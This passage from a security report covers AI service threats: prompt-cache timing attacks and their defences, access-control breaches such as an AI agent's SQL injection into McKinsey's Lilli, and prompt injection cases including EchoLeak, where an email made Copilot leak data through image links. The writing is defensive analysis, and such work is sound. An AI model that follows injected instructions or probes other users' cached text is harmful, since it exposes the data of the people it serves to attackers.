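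*SkillWatermark* identifies a similar weakness in attacks like Whisper Leak, which depend on whether their training data include the user's prompt. Its own attack avoids this by planting harmless-looking instructions that make the model's traffic form recognisable patterns. Padding designed for a passive eavesdropper may not stop someone who can influence what the model writes.

The health ministry from the earlier sections could remove much of the signal by turning off streaming for background work, such as overnight summaries of hospital reports. For live chat, it should choose a provider that pads its traffic and make sure its own application does too. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to another company's server. It keeps the local network from seeing which service the user is contacting and mixes the conversation with the user's other traffic, but the VPN company can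 still see the packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

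## Keeping customers apart on shared servers

A customer may be able to learn about another customer's requests with only an account at the same provider, whereas the eavesdropper in the last section had to watch the network. Both customers' requests can use the same cache, and the speed of an answer can show what the cache holds. A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent this, since it leaves timing visible.

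### What the prefix cache stores

While a server processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache described in the first section. A prefix cache keeps these results after the request ends. If a new request begins with the same text, the server loads the stored results and processes only what follows, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

The match has to start at the first token, because each token's results depend on everything before it. Two requests that open with the same contract can share the work on it, but not if one of them puts a greeting before the contract.

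Sharing saves a noticeable amount of time. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) measured savings of 68 milliseconds for a match of 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens on one type of Nvidia processor. Providers say they keep entries for between five minutes and 24 hours.

Suppose a rival bidder has obtained a 4,096-token draft of the merger agreement from the first section and wants to know whether anyone is working on it. Processing the draft takes 300 milliseconds and everything else takes 100. When the bidder sends the draft, the answer starts after 400 milliseconds if no one else has sent it recently, but after 100 if someone has. If other delays vary by only 30 milliseconds, a single request is enough to tell. With a 1,024-token draft and delays that vary by 90 milliseconds, a single request would reveal much less.

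A match shows only that someone who shares the cache recently sent the same opening text. It doesn't identify the sender, though a bidder who knows which firms are involved may be able to guess who it was.

Recovering unknown text is harder, because the attacker has to guess it piece by piece. This is most practical for a short gap in a standard form, such as a patient's name. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) masked personal details in four collections of prompts and asked a language model to fill them in. The model succeeded for 23 to 53 percent of the prompts that contained such details. This measures how guessable the details are, not how often an attacker could confirm them on a real server. The researchers also found that the timing difference grows with longer matches and larger models, and shrinks on faster processors. Under heavy load it almost disappears,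 because the wait in the queue is much longer than the time saved.

### The first demonstrations

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that only their own earlier requests could produce a match. They sent a prompt from one account, then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95 percent, and compared its response time with that of a prompt made of entirely new letters. They took 250 measurements of each kind, and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

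Eight services cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache among unrelated customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, two of the seven, did so only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organisation. Gu and colleagues recovered no other customer's text, but they inferred an unpublished fact about the design of OpenAI's embedding model, because only some designs can reuse a prefix when the ending differs. They told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

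"I Know What You Asked", a paper by Wu and colleagues published at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, presents PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs another customer's prompt one token at a time. According to Sun and Xiao, the attack depended on servers that handle requests with the longest cached match first, so the order in which answers came back revealed which of the attacker's guesses was right. The victim's text must also stay in the cache throughout many guesses.

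In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) later tested OptiLeak, an attack that uses the same signal, on three open models. It recovered 68 to 82 percent of the sensitive tokens it targeted, using up to 10,000 guesses for each. Their server handled one request at a time, which made the attack easier than it would be on a busy service.

The large providers now restrict sharing. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates customers by organisation, Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. Anthropic used to separate organisations and now separates workspaces within them. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, added isolation after a public security notice in 2025, but whoever installs it has to turn this on.

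### Refusing to share

The strictest defence gives each customer a separate cache, so nobody can time requests to find out whether they match another customer's text. But the provider must repeat work whenever two customers send the same text, and memory reserved for one customer may sit idle while another runs short.

A salt, which is a secret value mixed into the labels on stored blocks of text, gives nearly the same protection without dividing the memory. vLLM labels each block of 16 tokens with a code computed from the block's contents and the previous block's label, so mixing a salt into the first label changes every label after it. Blocks from two customers with different salts therefore never match, even if the customers send identical text. The protection fails if the provider reuses a salt or if some part of the system ignores it. Sun and Xiao cite research that detected matches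 behind a shared storage layer whose labels left out the salt.

The performance lost to isolation depends on how much text customers have in common. The table includes measurements from *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers.

| Workload | Effect of isolating customers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who mostly repeat their own text | 5.5% less work completed at full load | Sun and Xiao, *Isonomy* |
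| Customers who share many documents | 20% less work completed at full load | Sun and Xiao, *Isonomy* |
| Public prompts on a 14-billion-parameter model | Median wait for the first token rises by 44–46% | Yan and Zhang |
| 64 customers sharing one long opening, near full load | Wait rises from 0.54 to 1.86 seconds | Yan and Zhang |

The last row is an extreme case, because the repeated work pushed the server past its capacity. The first row better represents a hospital whose prompts are mostly its own patients' records.

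### Sharing text that looks harmless

A provider can try to share only text that contains nothing private. SafeKV, a 2025 design by Chu and colleagues, keeps every new cache entry private until it passes a series of checks. It uses simple rules to detect items such as telephone numbers, and language models to check the doubtful cases.

Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its published description because its code was not public. Its rules took about 8 milliseconds to run, and its small language model took 2.6 seconds. On one processor, the model used 2.6 of the 15.7 gigabytes available for the cache. SafeKV failed to protect about 3 percent of the prompts that contained private details. It missed indirect details such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

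Better detection would not solve the whole problem, because a request for public text can reveal a private interest. Sun and Xiao built an assistant that answered questions by looking up Wikipedia passages, then tried to tell which of four passages it had retrieved for another user. They were right 85 to 97 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, although they assumed the attacker knew when the user sent the question. If the health ministry's assistant retrieves a public page about a rare disease, an attacker who identifies the page could learn of an outbreak before the ministry announces it.

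### Sharing until reuse looks suspicious

CacheSolidarity and Mirage both track how customers use a text. CacheSolidarity ignores the text's meaning, while Mirage also factors in its sensitivity.

CacheSolidarity records which customer created each block of the cache. Suppose one clinic sends a standard form with a patient's name, and another sends the same form with a different name. The second clinic can reuse the form, but CacheSolidarity flags the last block the two have in common. From then on, other customers can reuse the text up to the flag, but they cannot match a name that someone else entered beyond it.

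Pennas and colleagues prove a limited guarantee about two caches that differ only in the contents of other customers' blocks. An attacker's request produces the same pattern of matches in both, provided that it doesn't match the first block, or any block that has not yet been flagged, in either cache. A secret is therefore unprotected if it is in the first block, or if the attacker guesses it correctly before anyone else has reused the text.

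CacheSolidarity added only 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per block, and its performance stayed within 5 to 10 percent of that of unrestricted sharing. It can also switch itself off when the server is so busy that matches are hard to detect. This saves time but makes its protection depend on a threshold that the operator chooses.

The protection secured 96 percent of prompts containing private details in tests where it was always on. That is reassuring if an attacker has to guess a name, but not if the attacker is the rival bidder, who already has the draft and needs only one try. Sun and Xiao detected the first match between customers almost every time. They could also detect the flags, because a flag changes how much of a later request matches. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that only full isolation is reliable when a customer needs absolute security.

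Mirage leaves the cache shared but delays answers when someone seems to be guessing. It keeps a score for each sensitive opening text. The tested version looked for names, medical conditions, legal terms and similar items, but a provider can also mark a whole service as sensitive. Each new continuation of a sensitive opening adds 1 to its score, which falls by 0.5 percent per second. The first continuation raises the score to 1 and gets a fast answer. A second soon afterwards raises it to nearly 2, above the threshold of 1, so Mirage delays the answer until a slow request without a match would have finished, and shifts the later tokens by the same amount. Without further attempts, a score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1.

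Yan and Zhang express the remaining leak as the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of the same answer when it is not. Answering at random scores 0, and always answering correctly scores 1. Once the delays begin, the advantage from each guess is at most the remaining difference between the first-token times of delayed matches and real misses, measured on the same scale. This holds only if Mirage treats the opening as sensitive and counts all the guesses towards the same score, and if the timing of later tokens adds no information.

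The estimate of 0.06 for the remaining difference comes from the smallest of the three models tested. The leak is probably larger on the largest model, where a program that examined the whole stream of tokens could rank a match ahead of a miss up to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even so, Mirage cut the success rate of three published attacks from as much as 92 percent to 0.4 percent or less.

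Mirage's delays don't occupy the processor. In one test, Mirage sustained about 1.6 times as much work as isolation, and tracking 10,000 sensitive openings took about 35 megabytes of ordinary memory. A legitimate first visitor waited 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 for someone under suspicion. But when all users shared one score, Mirage delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests, because many people asking different questions about the same document look like one person guessing. In a simulation, giving each verified user a separate score removed these delays, though an attacker with ten verified accounts would presumably get ten guesses without a delay.

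### Where the saved time goes

Delaying the matching request doesn't hide everything, because the requests queued behind it still finish sooner. If a match saves 68 milliseconds, the server starts each of them 68 milliseconds earlier. Sun and Xiao placed 16 requests behind a match of 1,024 tokens, and all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

An attacker with requests in that queue can therefore detect the match without looking at the answer that Mirage delays. When Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on a single server at up to half its capacity, one attempt revealed whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of 0.98 or more.

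This is strong evidence, but only for a single server and under several conditions. The attacker must already have the text and must reach the machine that holds it. The server must process requests in order of arrival, and other customers' requests must rarely interrupt the measurement. When four servers took requests in turn, the advantage of a single attempt fell to between 0.02 and 0.11. Sun and Xiao did not attack any commercial service.

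A positive result can mislead, as with the rare topics in the last section. The false alarm rate was at most 0.61 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if only one in 1,000 of the texts an attacker tries is in the cache, a positive result could be right as little as 14 percent of the time.

Random delays reduce the leak but slow answers considerably. To bring the advantage down to 0.1, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time shift, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer.

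Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on the benefit of sharing. Suppose that no single attempt gives an attacker an advantage greater than *ε*, that *k* other customers have sent a particular text, and that a customer's benefit can vary over a range *R*. Sharing that text can then improve the customer's average benefit by at most *R × k × ε*, so customers gain nothing from one another's text if *ε* is zero. For example, if waits range from zero to one second, five others have sent the text and *ε* is 0.01, sharing can shorten the average wait by at most 50 milliseconds.

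The proof assumes that customers stay within the provider's rate limits, and that those who share text don't change the length or timing of their later requests based on the content of an answer. Under these conditions, no scheduling method can give customers both the full benefit of sharing and complete secrecy.

The provider can still save time from matches between customers without giving customers faster answers. In Sun and Xiao's design, a simulated copy of the scheduler treats every match between customers as a miss, and the real server releases each answer at the simulated time. On one server this leaks nothing, if the provider can set a firm upper limit on how long each step takes, release answers at exact times, and ensure that other requests don't affect an answer's content. The processor sits idle for the time it saves, which may reduce the electricity bill. But the provider must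 add a small pause to every step that might contain a match, and within 0.4 to 50 seconds of constant heavy load, these pauses could outweigh the saving from one 1,024-token match.

### Hiding matches on a large service

*Isonomy* reaches a more hopeful conclusion for large services. Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google services could detect one another's activity. They sent either a very long prompt or a short one, then immediately sent another request and timed it. The long prompt clearly slowed its own answer, but they found no measurable effect on the other request. In the main runs, they put the advantage from watching the other request at no more than 0.037.

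If customers can't detect a neighbour's long prompt, they are unlikely to detect the smaller saving from a match, so it may be enough to delay only the matching request. Isonomy holds the answer to every matching request until it would have been ready without the match. It does this even between two users of the same account, unless they have joined a sharing group.

That moment is hard to work out on a service with many machines. A request that matches stored text usually goes to the machine holding that text, but without the match it might have joined another machine's queue. Isonomy picks the machine the request would have gone to, using only information that doesn't depend on the hidden match, and predicts when the request would have finished there. When Sun and Xiao removed this step, the leak returned. A system such as Mirage, which estimates the delay on the machine that handles the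 match, could therefore leak on a large cluster.

Isonomy then adds a small random wait. The design limits an attacker's advantage to a chosen value, set at 0.01 in the tests, if the system has an accurate model of how its prediction errors vary and every match finishes before the earliest possible release time. Real predictions don't fully meet these conditions. On up to eight machines, the measured advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The tests were less sensitive for the longest texts, where noise alone could produce an upper estimate of the advantage of about 0.2.

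Isonomy kept about 98 percent of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, more than isolation by account did in the first two rows of the earlier table. It lengthened the 90th-percentile wait for the first token by up to a quarter of a second. An alternative mode uses the time saved by a match to run other customers' work. This mode doesn't need to predict the finishing time, but it completed less work than isolation by account.

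The two papers by Sun and Xiao are compatible because they describe different settings. A hospital that runs one server for several departments resembles the laboratory, where requests in the queue reveal matches. A large commercial service may not resemble it, but its operator would have to repeat the test after changing its machines or scheduling.

### Deciding who may share

Both papers recommend drawing the boundary around people who trust one another, who may be far fewer than the users of one account. Researchers have found gateways that serve many clients through one account, which puts all the clients in one cache even if the provider separates accounts perfectly. The health ministry rated how easily a hostile state could read signals from shared servers at 2 out of 5. That rating seems reasonable for a direct connection to a provider that separates organisations, but too low for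 a connection through such a gateway.

| Workload | Who may share the cache |
|---|---|
| One person's continuing conversation | That person |
| A company's standing instructions or public manuals | All its staff, if it doesn't matter who uses them or when |
| Patient records, draft contracts, price negotiations | Only people already allowed to read them |
| Clients of a gateway or reseller | Each client separately, with its own salt |
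| An agent that reads web pages or incoming email | That session only, because hidden instructions could make it test for other people's text |

Setting narrow limits on text reuse doesn't have to make servers repeat much work. In one of *Isonomy*'s artificial workloads, 89 percent of the reusable text came from earlier in the same conversation.

A customer should ask the provider which users share a cache, how long entries last, and whether the answers are the same for every model, since OpenAI's chat and embedding models differed in 2024. If requests go through a gateway, the customer should also ask whether it passes on a separate salt for each client.

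The customer can also test the boundary with random text and two accounts of its own in different organisations, if the provider's terms allow it. With the timings from the rival bidder's example, the results would look like this:

| Text sent | If isolation works | If isolation has failed |
|---|---|---|
| New random text | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Text the same account sent before | 100 ms | 100 ms |
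| Text only the other account sent before | 400 ms | 100 ms |

Real timings overlap, so the customer would compare many of them. The middle row shows whether the test can detect a match. Many services also report how many tokens came from the cache. If an account sends random text it has never sent before and that count is above zero, this is clearer evidence than any timing.

A test that finds no sharing is weaker evidence than one that finds it. The two accounts may have reached different machines, the cache entry may have expired, or a busy server may have hidden the difference in timing. A provider that delays matches, as Isonomy does, would also pass the test while keeping everyone's text in one cache. A hospital should therefore have the boundary between customers written into its contract and repeat the test when the provider changes its service.

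## Restricting access to stored conversations, settings and internal systems

A missing login check can expose years of conversations at once, whereas timing attacks on a shared cache work slowly and reveal only a fact or two at a time. In 2026, ordinary faults of this kind in access control affected the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI developer Anthropic. As far as public accounts show, nobody had to trick a model or break encryption.

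### McKinsey's chatbot

Lilli is a chatbot that McKinsey built for its 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's research and discuss clients' business. On 28 February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall set an AI agent on it, with no password and no inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the agent's route:

1. The agent found a public manual for Lilli's programming interface. It listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests, and 22 of them didn't ask for a login.
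2. One of the 22 saved employees' searches to a database. Each request contained named fields, such as a field called "query" holding the words of the search. The software handled the contents safely but pasted the field names straight into its command to the database, so anyone could put a command of their own where a name belonged. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software.
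3. The database's error messages repeated the agent's field names, which gave away how the command was built. After 15 attempts, the agent was receiving real data.
4. Within two hours, it could read and change the entire database.

The database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. The agent also reached 728,000 files and 95 sets of system prompts and model settings. CodeWall's founder told the technology news site The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model fees.

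These figures come from CodeWall, which sells such tests. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact commands, so outsiders can't confirm every count. The count of 46.5 million messages looks high. McKinsey has reported just over 500,000 prompts a month. Even with an answer to each prompt, it would take almost four years to reach that total, and Lilli launched in 2023. Use may have grown, or the count may include messages between programs.

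McKinsey (2026) said that it fixed the flaw within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. This conflicts less with CodeWall's account than it seems to, because CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could reach and says it looked at no more than it needed. But the flaw had existed for more than two years, and the reliability of the investigation's finding depends on the quality of the logs from that period.

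McKinsey did not require a login on every endpoint, and it had no second safeguard to limit what the search function could do in the database. Its own scanners and hired testers had missed the flaw, but its channel for reporting flaws worked. McKinsey had published a policy for outside researchers, which was one reason the agent picked it as a target, and it closed the open endpoints the day after CodeWall's email.

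### The guessed address of Claude Mythos

The contractors who obtained a key to the restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, mentioned in the second section, also had to know where to find the model. Press reports of what appears to be the same incident explain how they knew.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to LiteLLM, the gateway program described in the first section. One group of hackers compromised LiteLLM, and another used that compromise to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The data revealed how Anthropic named its models and organised its files. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had some access to Anthropic's services, and the group that gained access to Mythos used the leaked details to guess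 the model's address.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 7 April, the day the company announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

The guess was less decisive than press accounts suggest, because an address is useless if the server requires a key and checks that its holder may use that model. Here that check was either missing or faulty. The separation between the contractor's environment and Anthropic's own systems held. In April, Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of the access spreading further.

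### Cathedral's route through business software

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, entered some of Anthropic's internal systems in October 2026. Its researchers were taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic says they first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. Cathedral's agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

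Cathedral says it found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had access to a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations.

According to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day. Anthropic then switched off the software until its supplier had fixed it.

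In its draft report, Cathedral describes the episode as a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells security tools and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

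Stamos's view fits the facts both sides accept. Anthropic had given outside software more access to its internal systems than it could safely control, but it kept those systems separate from the ones that store conversations and model weights.

### A leak without an intruder

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Software companies often compress a program before release, which makes the code hard to read. A map file links the compressed version to the original so that engineers can trace errors. Anthropic left a map file in the public package, and anyone could follow it to the full source. Futurism's *Agent Leak* quotes the company calling this "human error, not a security breach".

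*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that earlier that month, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system had revealed information about Mythos before its announcement. A simple automatic check that blocks the release of any package containing a map file would have prevented the Claude Code leak.

### Why secrecy is a poor substitute for a lock

Anyone who knew the addresses of Lilli's files could download them. As with Mythos, the owner was relying partly on outsiders' ignorance, which fails because people name things by habit and outsiders can guess the names. If a company's habits leave 10,000 plausible addresses, a program trying ten a second will test them all in under 17 minutes. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Each person can also have their own key, so the owner can cancel one person's access and see from the logs what that key opened,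 which a shared address doesn't allow. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

A secret system prompt is even weaker, because the model reads it before answering every user. Users can often get the model to repeat it, or can work out its rules from what the model refuses to do. Suppose the law firm from the first section tells its assistant never to show the merger team's documents to other staff. If the assistant can still fetch those documents for anyone, someone outside the team may get them by wording a question cleverly. The firm's software should check the user's permissions before giving the model any document. Passwords and keys should never be in the prompt. The firm may still keep its prompt private for commercial reasons, as long as publishing it would do no serious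 harm.

Stopping outsiders from changing the prompt matters more than hiding it. CodeWall's agent could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single command, for example to slip confidential details into text that consultants would paste into clients' documents. CodeWall says such a change leaves no trace in the logs, but the owner can set up the database to record every change, and a simple program can compare the live prompt with an approved copy every few minutes. D'Angelo recommends managing prompts and retrieval rules as controlled settings instead of storing them as ordinary data that the application can edit.

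### Putting access controls in order

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access their job requires. It comes first because the other controls work better when fewer people and programs have access. A provider's billing staff, for example, need token counts but not conversations. Lilli's search function needed only to add rows to one table, a list of searches. If its database account had allowed nothing else, CodeWall's agent could have used the same flaw only to add junk rows to that table.

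Permissions are hard to keep narrow as people change jobs and engineers ask for wide access in case something breaks at night. A provider can instead offer emergency access that ends after an hour and alerts the security team.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. A thief who copies an eight-hour key in the afternoon can't use it the next day. Expiry does much less against a dishonest contractor, who can log in again and get a new key.

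A provider should require a second person's approval for anything that could expose many records or change how the system behaves, such as a bulk export or a new system prompt. If one employee in 1,000 would take a bribe and the software picked the approver at random, both the requester and the approver would be corrupt in about one request in a million. In practice, people ask a friend, who approves the request without looking. The software should therefore choose the approver and show them exactly what the requester will receive. Approval takes time, so it suits rare actions better than routine ones.

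Provider staff who can open the Frankfurt hospital's logs should not automatically be able to open the health ministry's. Storing each customer's records separately, with separate keys, keeps one mistake from exposing every customer's records. Keeping the keys to German logs with staff in Germany also helps protect those logs from the American legal orders discussed earlier. Encrypting one large shared store gives less protection, because an intruder who takes over the application may be able to use its keys. However, separation makes it harder for a provider to notice an attack spread over several customers' accounts.

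A company should limit its suppliers' access as strictly as its employees'. It should list every outside program connected to its systems, record what each can read, and disconnect those it no longer uses. It should also ask about its suppliers' own suppliers, since the leak that helped expose Mythos began at LiteLLM and passed through Mercor. Security certificates are weak evidence that a supplier is secure. Tom's Hardware cites a report that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from another company. Support staff should see a conversation only when the customer opens it to them for a particular problem.

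Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes need deeper access than any customer has. Hurel and colleagues list risks including accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. They recommend time limits and access based on need, with each safeguard assigned to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also warn against limits so strict that evaluators can't assess the model meaningfully. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model needs little more than an account with an end date. Someone examining the inner workings of an unreleased model could work on the developer's own machines, so that no copy of the model leaves them.

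Finally, the provider should record every read of a conversation and have other people review the record. If 100 support staff each open 20 conversations a day, nobody can check all 2,000 reads by hand, but software can flag any that don't match a customer's request for help. Reviewers can also check a random sample. If they check 5 percent of reads and recognise every improper one they see, an employee who opens 50 conversations without cause has about an 8 percent chance of escaping notice, but one who opens a single conversation has a 95 percent chance. Sampling therefore catches habitual snooping but rarely catches a bribed employee looking for information about one merger. Telling customers about each read would help catch that employee, because the law firm would know it had not asked for support.

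### How research methods get out

A provider can keep its model weights on a few servers, but a valuable training method may be short enough to explain in a single conversation. RAND's Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's progress could do with one processor what had previously taken almost three.

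Methods exist in code on laptops, in documents and chat messages, and in people's heads. RAND's experts rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Employees can also accidentally reveal a method at a conference or a party.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. Cathedral gained access to Slack messages that included discussions of advanced models. Yildirim reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI is looking into whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government.

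RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know a complete method and few devices hold it. The measures become stricter at each of its five levels:

| Level | What a company would do |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Follow ordinary good security practice |
| 3 | Classify information formally, watch for disloyal insiders, divide its networks and check its suppliers |
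| 4–5 | Work in isolated, shielded facilities, vet staff to government standards, and restrict researchers' travel and communication |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading developers can probably start on the first three levels now, but may need government help with the top two. They leave each company to decide which level each method deserves.

The stricter levels would slow research because researchers make progress by talking to one another. They also wouldn't prevent a large, lawful leak, since people who move to a competitor take their experience with them. Level 3 looks like a sensible aim for most methods. A company can also stop automatically transcribing research meetings, because an intruder can search a transcript of a conversation that a spy would otherwise have had to overhear.

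### Deleting conversations or keeping them to catch misuse

Deleting stored conversations is the surest way to protect them. If McKinsey's Lilli had deleted chats after 30 days, CodeWall would probably have found about a million messages instead of 46.5 million, based on McKinsey's published usage figures. Zero data retention goes further, leaving almost nothing for a thief to steal or a court to obtain from the provider.

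It also removes the record a provider needs to spot an attack spread over many requests. If a criminal hijacked the Frankfurt hospital's account to plan attacks on other hospitals, login records would show that someone used the account, but not what they asked.

Anthropic prioritised detection in June 2026, when it introduced the 30-day rule described in the first section. The rule applied even to organisations with zero data retention (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Businesses objected that this made the best models difficult to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that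 enterprise customers can now keep the records on their own servers.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records that Anthropic uses to detect misuse are kept in the customer's own cloud storage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer controls the encryption keys, decides who has access and logs each use. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse and send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that nobody at Anthropic reads the flagged material, so the customer's staff must review it.

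In August, OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, which Willing describes as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers. The French developer Mistral simply excludes customers with zero data retention from abuse monitoring on its API, according to terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. This gives those customers more privacy, but they lose a warning that someone may have hijacked their account.

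Anthropic's system moves the risk of a leak without removing it. Popular AI (2026) made the same point before the launch in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, arguing that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one must exist. A court can still order the hospital to produce its copy, and the hospital may be easier to steal from than Anthropic. A small clinic with no security staff might not read its alerts.

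The system also depends on the customer being honest. It works for a bank whose employee is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know. If the customer itself is planning an attack, the alert goes to the attacker, so Anthropic has to be more careful about whom it accepts as a customer.

A hospital that can handle the alerts is probably better off keeping the records itself. It should put them in a separate account with different administrators and a fixed deletion date. The chatbot should be able to add records to that account but not read them back, so that a flaw like the one in Lilli would not expose the whole archive.

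## Limiting what connected tools can send out

An assistant with permission to read a file can leak it even if every login check works. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If a lawyer asks for a summary of the day's email and one message contains instructions for the assistant, the assistant may carry them out. An attacker doesn't need an account to do this, which is called prompt injection, only a way to put text where the model will read it.

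Prompt injection can cause a leak when an assistant has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can influence, and has some way to send information out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says such attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Even an assistant that can't send email can leak data by loading a web page or picture, because whoever runs the site receives the requested address, which can contain the data.

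### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send out a company's secrets. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from published accounts, without repeating the attack.

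The attacker's email took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive details into the address of a picture in its answer. When the answer was displayed, the request to load the picture sent those details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Any email or file that Copilot could read for that employee could have leaked this way.

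Three checks failed:

- A filter looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but missed one way of writing them.
- The chat window loaded pictures only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch other addresses on request, so it relayed the data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. It also began stripping such links and pictures from incoming outside text. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

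Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that researchers found in February 2024, in which a malicious email made Copilot hide inbox data in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but Copilot could still read private data and strangers' emails and send data out. Aim Security reported EchoLeak six months after the fix.

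### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The attackers began in June by infecting the computer of an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a malicious coding test onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). One of those two machines held a credential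 for installing programs on Binance's servers, and nine days later the attackers used it to empty the wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The rest was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal also calls it the first large incident to bring to public attention what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The theft from users of the Drift chatbot a year earlier was similar, but those attackers stole the chatbot's credentials and didn't need the chatbot itself.

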